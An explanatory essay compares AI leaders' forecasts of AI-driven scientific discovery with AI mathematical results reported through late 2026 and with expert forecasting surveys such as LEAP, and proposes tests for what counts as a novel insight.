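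People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision. It would study AI itself, including how to make AI act as people intend, rather than medicine or physics.

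Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much broader forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It would work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory experiments through a computer, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei returned to the forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Anthropic has repeated it several times in different words.

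| Date | Source | When powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's first essay | "as early as 2026", or possibly much later |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page about its advice to the White House | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| March 2025 | The advice itself, from Anthropic (2025) | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
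| January 2026 | Amodei's second essay | "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's policy page | "In the next few years" |

The web page of March 2025 has the firmest wording, but it attributes to Amodei's first essay a prediction that he hadn't made there. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he told Bloomberg in November 2024 that 2026 was the earliest date for powerful AI and not necessarily the most likely one, though he would bet on it arriving this decade. His earliest date moved from 2026 to 2027 in the fifteen months between the essays. The policy page of August 2026 also changes the standard from Nobel level in "most" fields to Nobel level in "many".

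Only Amodei attaches a growth figure to his forecast. In his second essay, he wrote that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, and credited the range to his first. But the first essay's section on growth gave 20% as a "dream scenario" for developing countries, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. His precedent was the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. They were catching up with richer countries, largely by adopting existing technology. The United States has nobody to catch up with, so the precedent is weak evidence of whether it could grow by 10%. Even 20% would fall short of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

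Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. According to *Timeline for AGI* (2025), a summary of his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he would test a candidate system on tens of thousands of mental tasks. He would also look for "lighthouse moments", such as an AI inventing a new scientific conjecture or a game as deep as Go.

In February 2026 he proposed a harder test, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, in which researchers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The 1911 cutoff makes this somewhat easier than it sounds. Einstein had published his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in 1907, and in 1911 he predicted that gravity bends starlight, so the training data would include the central clue. The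 AI would still need to finish the theory, which took Einstein another four years.

### How much each forecast requires

Altman forecast that AI systems capable of novel insights will exist, so one system that makes one modest discovery could fulfil the forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called it a bold prediction, depending on what "novel insights" means. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* interpreted it as a leap from recognising patterns to genuine discovery. Under that interpretation, it would take much stronger evidence to show that the forecast had come true.

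| Forecast | Date | Fields | Would one new result fulfil it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's novel insights | 2026 | Any | Yes, on a loose reading |
| OpenAI's research intern | September 2026 | AI research | It doesn't need a new idea |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | March 2028 | AI research | No, it has to do research regularly |
| Amodei's powerful AI | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | Most sciences, programming, writing | No |
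| Hassabis's AGI | 50% by 2030 | Everything the human mind can do | No, though a great invention would be strong evidence |

An AI that proved one new theorem in 2026 would have almost no effect on economic growth. In the idea production function, growth depends on total research effort, so the number and cost of the useful ideas AI produces each year would matter far more than when it produces its first one.

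Amodei thinks powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology, such as a new way to edit genes, at least ten times as often as they happen now. He thinks biology gets about one a year and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress, so the faster rate would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He assumes AI would perform or direct nearly everything biologists do, which is considerably more automation than Benjamin Jones's model requires for a tenfold speed-up.

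### Five tests for a novel insight

Anyone who wants to judge Altman's forecast has to supply the definition he left out. Five questions cover most of what people are likely to dispute:

1. Is the result correct? A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a claim about the cause of a disease may take years of experiments.
2. Was it unknown? It has to be new to the world, not just to the person who asked. Checking this means searching old papers, including those that describe the same thing in different terms.
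3. Does it matter to specialists? The product of two random fifty-digit numbers is almost certainly a correct result that nobody has written down, but no mathematician would want it.
4. Did the system supply the key idea? If a chemist suggests borrowing a method from another field and the AI works out the details, the insight is the chemist's.
5. Can it be repeated? A system that can find novel insights should be able to find more than one.

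It is often hard to tell whether a person or the AI supplied the key idea. People may have chosen the problem, hinted at an approach, or picked out one good answer from thousands of bad ones. A full record of what they typed and what the system produced would settle many disputes.

The repetition test guards against luck. Suppose a system has one chance in a thousand of solving any given open problem, and a company tries it on a thousand of them. The chance of at least one success is about 63%. If the company announced the success but not how many attempts failed, outsiders couldn't distinguish this system from one that solves half the problems it tries. A low success rate is less of a problem where computers can check the answers, because failures then waste only computing time.

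### Three invented cases

Suppose a mathematician gives an AI a problem her field considers open and gets back a short, correct proof. A month later, a colleague finds the same argument in an obscure 1974 paper. The result wasn't new, and if the AI took the argument from the paper, the key idea belongs to the paper's author. Recovering the proof was still useful because specialists had forgotten it existed. If the AI worked out the proof without ever having seen the paper, that would be good evidence that it could find new proofs too. Hassabis's test relies on the same reasoning. However, outsiders can rarely check whether a paper was in a model's training data.

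In the second case, engineers want to fit as many antennas as possible on a satellite panel. They write a program that scores any layout, and an AI generates ten million variations on the best layouts so far. One of them holds 41 antennas, beating the old record of 40. The result is correct, new and of some interest to specialists. But the engineers chose the problem and the scoring rule, and nobody can explain why the winning layout works. Whether it counts as an insight depends on whether an insight must include understanding. The method would also work on other problems where a computer can score the answers.

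In the third case, an AI reads thousands of reports on failed batteries. It proposes that a property nobody has measured explains failures that engineers had blamed on separate causes. Laboratories take six years to build instruments and confirm the idea, and a new field of research forms around it.

| Test | Recovered proof | Record layout | Battery concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | Yes, after six years |
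| Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matters to specialists | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Key idea from the system | No, if it copied the paper | Partly | Yes |
| Repeatable | Yes, as a way of searching old papers | Yes, where computers can score answers | Not yet known |

The record layout would fulfil Altman's forecast on a loose reading, but on a strict reading only the battery concept would come close, and it would still have to be repeated. None of the three would fulfil Amodei's forecast, which requires this kind of ability across most of science.

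The deadline also affects which insights can count. If an AI had proposed the battery concept in March 2026, nobody could have confirmed it by December. The clearest successes in so short a period will probably come from mathematics and software, where results can be checked quickly. These may not be the most economically valuable insights.

### Wolf's objection

Digital Watch's *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas* reported that experts were cautious about whether true scientific insight was within reach. Earlier in 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, had replied to Amodei's first essay with a detailed objection.

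In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf recalls that he got top marks throughout school and could predict exam questions, but found as a doctoral student that he was a "mediocre researcher". He could extend known theories but rarely questioned them. In his view, great scientists have a different skill from good students, which is asking questions that contradict what everyone has learned. Copernicus argued that the Earth orbits the Sun against nearly all the knowledge of his day, which Wolf compares to a model contradicting its entire training data.

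He argues that AI developers aim at something else. They measure progress with tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which consist of very hard questions with known answers. They also train models to be helpful and agreeable. If current trends continue, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of Amodei's country of geniuses.

Wolf's standard for a breakthrough is extremely high. He expected AI to soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said it wouldn't count. He also excludes "move 37", a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program that people often cite as evidence of machine creativity, because the program was working on a problem that the rules of Go already defined. Inventing Go would count, as would connecting two unrelated areas of mathematics to open a new one. Fortune (2025) reported him making the same argument in June,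 the month of Altman's essay. Both could be right, since a modest new result could fulfil Altman's forecast without meeting Wolf's standard.

### Replies to Wolf

Amodei and Wolf both cite the gene-editing tool CRISPR but draw opposite lessons from it. CRISPR is part of the immune system of bacteria, and both say that scientists knew about it from the 1980s but took 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Wolf thinks this shows how rarely people question what a familiar thing is for. Amodei thinks it shows that discoveries are available to anyone clever enough to connect known facts, and that a system that has read all of biology should be good at connecting them.

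Both accounts simplify the history. Researchers noticed the unusual DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them for immunity until 2007. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using them for gene editing five years later. Researchers spent much of the intervening time finding out what the sequences did, which took experiments as well as good questions. The case therefore only partly supports either man, and it gives more support to Amodei's warning that intelligence can't speed up every experiment.

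Another reply is that science might still speed up a great deal if people kept asking the questions and AI made the rest of research faster. Suppose breakthroughs account for half of progress and continue at their old rate, while AI makes the other half ten times as fast. If the two halves add up, total progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. But Amodei and Wolf agree that breakthroughs matter most, and Amodei thinks most other progress in biology follows from them. In that case asking good questions would be a weak link, because ordinary research would soon run out of breakthroughs to build on and the speed-up would fade.

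Agreeableness may also be easier to fix than Wolf's phrase suggests, since it comes partly from how companies train assistants. In *Artificial Iconoclasts*, his response to Wolf, Siegler suggests that AI might need a foil. A company could, for example, train one model to attack another's assumptions. But it is easy to produce objections and hard to recognise the rare one that is right. Wolf claims only that models won't bring scientific revolutions until someone finds a way to reward them for questioning what they know. He suggests testing them on a recent discovery they haven't seen, though he admits this is hard with models trained on nearly everything.

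Wolf's standard would also exclude most working scientists. By his own account, he was an average researcher who developed variations on known theories, and much paid research does the same. An AI that could do such work cheaply would increase research effort even if it never produced anything like Einstein's work. Wolf's objection is therefore much stronger against Amodei's compressed century than against Altman's forecast.

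### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Optimistic forecasts can help company heads attract investors, customers and staff. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that companies praising AI's benefits can sound like propagandists.

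Anthropic's March 2025 forecast introduced its requests to the US government for tighter controls on chip exports, another 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and faster government adoption of AI. Each request is more persuasive if powerful AI is less than two years away, and at least the last two would help Anthropic's business. OpenAI's intern has a different problem, because OpenAI set the target, defined success and measured the result.

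On the other hand, the leaders see models months before outsiders do. Amodei based his January 2026 forecast partly on five years inside Anthropic and on how the next few months of models were "shaping up". TechCrunch's *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year* (2025) accused Altman of hyping AGI, but also said that his essays often contain hints about what OpenAI is working on. A forecast that a company will build something within eighteen months may describe a project the company has already started.

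This knowledge is most useful for predicting what the next models will do. It is much less useful for assessing the 10–20% growth figure, because growth also depends on how quickly hospitals, factories and governments change. Amodei wrote in his first essay that he was less confident about AI's effect on economic growth than about its ability to invent technologies, because people constrain the economy in many ways.

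## What AI systems had discovered by late 2026

By early December 2026, AI systems had produced hundreds of results that appear correct and new. Most of the well-documented ones are in mathematics, where software can check an answer. If an AI writes a proof in a programming language called Lean, mathematicians can accept it without trusting the AI, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this statement is the problem they wanted to solve.

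### From old papers to new proofs

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

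These solutions are not novel, because their key ideas came from the papers. The search was still useful. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians who ran it, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, had asked ChatGPT to find lost solutions, and it did that well. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection published the next month, avoided the confusion by covering rediscoveries, literature searches, joint work with researchers and new results in separate chapters.

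In the months after the episode, AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved. Most of these still came from literature search, but in many cases a model combined existing theorems into a new or improved solution, often in conversation with a mathematician. For problem 1196, according to Physics World, Liam Price simply prompted a language model.

In another early success, an AI solved one of a list of research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The problem was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and couldn't settle then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. The discovery was modest, as Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to merit publication in a standard specialist journal.

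A much more important result came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this maximum grew only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than he thought possible, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the maximum exceeds n^1.014 for infinitely many values of n.

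Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it. He left open whether the model had made a conceptual leap or followed a route that people had neglected. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

### FrontierMath Erdős

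Announcements of successes don't show how often a system fails. In May 2026, a proof-searching system called AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%.

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős applies the same kind of count to harder problems. Bloom's site lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. For the benchmark, he chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially difficult and interesting. Epoch AI quotes him as requiring that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems that met this standard.

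Every model works on the same 68 problems with the same software, no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. This setup covers all five tests fairly well, since Lean checks correctness, Bloom vouches for novelty and interest, nobody gives the model ideas, and 68 attempts under equal conditions show whether it can repeat a success.

But a problem can look open because nobody has found the existing solution, as happened in the October 2025 episode. A proof might also do little more than finish somebody else's argument, or combine known techniques in a way that amounts to real research. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that introduces the benchmark, acknowledges that a given solution can be hard to classify.

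A score at $300 per problem is also a better guide to what an ordinary mathematician could expect from AI than a count of everything AI has ever solved. That count shows what AI can do for somebody with a large budget. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each $300 attempt. It will usually fail that problem on the benchmark, but a company that pays $6,000 for twenty independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

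### The Navier–Stokes problem

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to model how air and water flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer is yes, at least when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean.

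OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also passed the most useful findings between groups. This was more guidance than a single prompt, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff supplied the mathematics.

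Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed, but the outside force this required was too irregular for the prize. The AI agents found a way to keep the force smooth. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two men the heroes of the story. The system therefore gets only partial credit on the fourth test.

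Two other researchers, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disputed where OpenAI's ideas had come from. They had just released results on closely related equations, and had used OpenAI's tools in their work. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their drafts. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the work before its release, though it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, but outsiders have no way to check that.

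The proof itself is less in doubt, although on 6 October Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and a colleague showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked one proof while people have been struggling to read the other. The Clay Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider a prize until a solution has been in print for two years and has won general acceptance.

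### The 722 manuscripts

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The most ambitious include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time.

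That is good evidence of repeatability. The average result took only about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, whereas OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at several million dollars. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta's reporting (summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres, 2026), so people probably supplied few of the ideas, although OpenAI hasn't published the prompts.

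The results are less certain than the Navier–Stokes proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of an error in a plus or minus sign, and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even those need further checks. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of them, including the check that the code proves the intended statement.

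Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, other mathematicians can't tell whether the model does equally well across the subject or mostly succeeds on certain kinds of problem. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the manuscripts' publication marked the start of a new era.

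### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and those positions determine how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code.

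The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the code successfully, and several separately written programs checked the proof, so a bug in Lean itself is unlikely to explain the result. This is stronger verification than most human proofs receive, although no person has read the whole argument.

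Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, by his own account, and supplied key steps that he can't yet fully explain, so the two share credit for the ideas. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public the same week, but the company's interest in good publicity doesn't affect whether the code is correct. The Clay Institute hadn't decided by early December whether to award him the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

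OpenAI claimed in October to have solved part of another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the problem asks mathematicians to give the theory a rigorous mathematical foundation and then prove it has a property called the mass gap. OpenAI's model proved only the first part. Five physicists chosen by the company confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code matches that part of the problem, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had kept private.

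The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. That suggests AI can do a great deal when it is clear how to proceed but too few people are qualified to do the work. Witten thinks there is no such clear approach to the mass gap, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

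### Discoveries without a proof checker

AI's discoveries in biology are harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group may have supplied the key idea. Comparing what the researchers gave Claude with what it added would show how much credit Claude deserves.

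Peer-reviewed studies of Google's "AI co-scientist", a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, provide clearer evidence. In one test, described in the journal *Cell* in 2025, José Penadés and colleagues asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer by experiment but had not yet published it. The system's leading hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA travels in particles that pick up tails from various viruses. The system couldn't have copied the complete answer, but an earlier paper from the same laboratory contained an important part of it.

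In a second study, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Guan and colleagues ran the experiments after the system had made its suggestions. It proposed three classes of drug for treating liver scarring, and drugs from two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Earlier research had already linked some drugs of this kind to scarring, so the novelty was limited. It would take years of trials to establish whether the drugs help patients.

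Some questions in AI research can't be checked by a program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went much the same way. The study covered only two papers, and the judges may not have been neutral, because they had their own answers to the same questions. Even so, the results suggest that AI can do the work of a research project more easily than it can reach a conclusion that specialists will accept.

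### Scoring Altman's forecast

| Case | Correct | Unknown | Matters to specialists | Key idea from the system | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's Erdős solutions, 2025 | Yes | No | Somewhat | No | Yes, as literature search |
| Unit distance counterexample | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Not from one case |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes, in Lean | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not from one case |
| 722 manuscripts | Probably most | Probably most | Varies widely | Probably, for most | Yes, on about 9% of problems |
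| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, in Lean | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not from one case |
| Gene-transfer hypothesis | Yes | Only outside the laboratory | Yes | Partly | Not from one case |

The unit distance counterexample fulfilled a loose reading of Altman's forecast by May 2026. A stricter reading requires a system to repeatedly supply the key ideas for significant results, and AI has probably also met that standard in mathematics. If the 42% figure applies to OpenAI's 372 groups of results, more than 150 of the groups have Lean proofs. The conclusion would hold even if a fair number of those turned out to be trivial or misstated.

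If an insight must include understanding, the record is weaker. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. But the number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge's release of a proof that nobody yet understands, and wrote that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

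None of these results clearly meets Wolf's standard of asking revolutionary questions, because people posed the famous problems. Several mathematicians suspect, however, that the model is generating problems itself. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because they are so specialised or run against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

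Outside mathematics, the strict reading remains unproven. In the biological cases, AI made good suggestions to scientists who already knew a lot about the answer. Amodei's broader forecast is much further from coming true.

### Why mathematical success may not spread

OpenAI's model failed on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 mathematical problems, but those failures used only computing time. If an AI proposed 4,000 treatments with the same success rate, and each needed a $100,000 experiment to test it, finding the good ones would cost $400 million, or about $1.1 million per success. That might still be a bargain for valuable drugs, but laboratories would need the staff and equipment to run thousands of experiments, and many treatments that worked in the laboratory would later fail in patients.

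A proof checked in Lean is also correct whether or not anybody understands it. Medicine and materials science have no comparable check, so explanations matter more there. A doctor who doesn't know why a treatment works can't easily predict which patients it will harm.

Understanding takes time even in mathematics. If a specialist needed a month to study each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, studying them all would take 60 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of science to a road with a crowded toll booth fits this case. But AI can also help with the checking. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a proposed 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

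The most celebrated proofs have little economic value so far. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so the Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use. Buckmaster thinks understanding the equations better could eventually improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift, but that depends on people extracting ideas from the proofs. Witten doesn't expect the Yang–Mills result to change how physicists work either.

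Computer science may offer a more direct route to useful technology. In October, OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. If the disproof is right, faster methods exist than researchers thought possible, with potential uses from database management to computational biology. But a method that is faster in theory can still be far too slow to run on a real computer, so someone would have to find a practical version before it could save companies money.

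## What surveyed experts expect of AI capabilities and discovery

In 2025, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel repeatedly since June 2025.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 heavily cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The same questions go to 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

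For most questions, panelists see past data and then give a central estimate, which they think the true figure is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. They also give a low estimate, which they think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate, which they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The institute pays them partly for accuracy, using a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

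### Forecasts about discovery

The 60% is a median, and the experts' estimates varied widely. A quarter of them gave the Millennium forecast a probability below 30%, and another quarter gave it one above 81%.

The event came surprisingly early, though that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and even 81% only about 10%. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year a lower chance than that. The disputes over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof matter little here, because the forecast also covers substantial help from AI.

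The median LEAP expert expected 25% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available only after 2022. The lowest quarter of experts expected less than 10%, and the highest quarter expected at least 50%. Unusually, superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, at 45%, while the public expected 15%.

A share of sales doesn't show whether medicine is advancing faster. If drug companies switched entirely to AI methods but found the same number of equally good drugs, the share would eventually reach 100% with no extra progress.

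The median expert thought the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI would rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. This forecast has a similar limit, because a paper can count even if AI didn't supply the idea behind it. For example, a team might use AI to sort medical scans in a study it devised itself.

### Three scenarios for 2030

LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for overall AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks, independently develops new cures for cancer, outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

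The slow scenario still includes a good deal of progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) reproduces the full description, in which AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In science, AI writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems, so nearly all breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people.

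The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same working time. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would exceed this cost limit by millions of dollars. The October manuscripts, which needed far less computing, would probably meet it. In mathematics, then, AI had already gone beyond the slow scenario by late 2026, but this is not evidence about its abilities in other areas, such as household chores or cancer research.

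LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The institute first reported the 23% and 28% as the chances experts gave those scenarios, which the question hadn't asked for.

The share of a panel that an economist expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because some people will overrate slower progress. Her best estimate of the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress.

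titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out this problem and credits Bouchard with noticing it. Many panelists probably answered the simpler question by mistake, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages and nothing at the end reminded readers what they were estimating. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had. The 23% is therefore a mixture of answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

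The institute corrected its report, and a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario fits best. The institute asked indirectly so that it could score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a second question for scoring, which would have avoided the problem with little extra effort.

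Bouchard originally complained that panelists had no option for AI that hardly improves. Calling so much progress "slow" might also lead them to expect more than they otherwise would. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. The reply addresses the missing option but not the label's possible influence. To measure that influence, the institute would have to give some panelists a different set of scenarios and compare the answers.

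### The panel and the company heads

Murphy and colleagues conclude that most LEAP forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. That is true of forecasts about general ability, but several of the usual comparisons are between forecasts of different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents to Wave 8 of LEAP, from April and May 2026, gave a median 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

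People often quote 2050 without mentioning that it assumes AGI will arrive at some point. Combining the two medians gives a rough idea of how much that assumption matters. With an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance is 20% by 2039 and passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues cite two more forecasts, both about AI research. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines more hardware with better software, would triple by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

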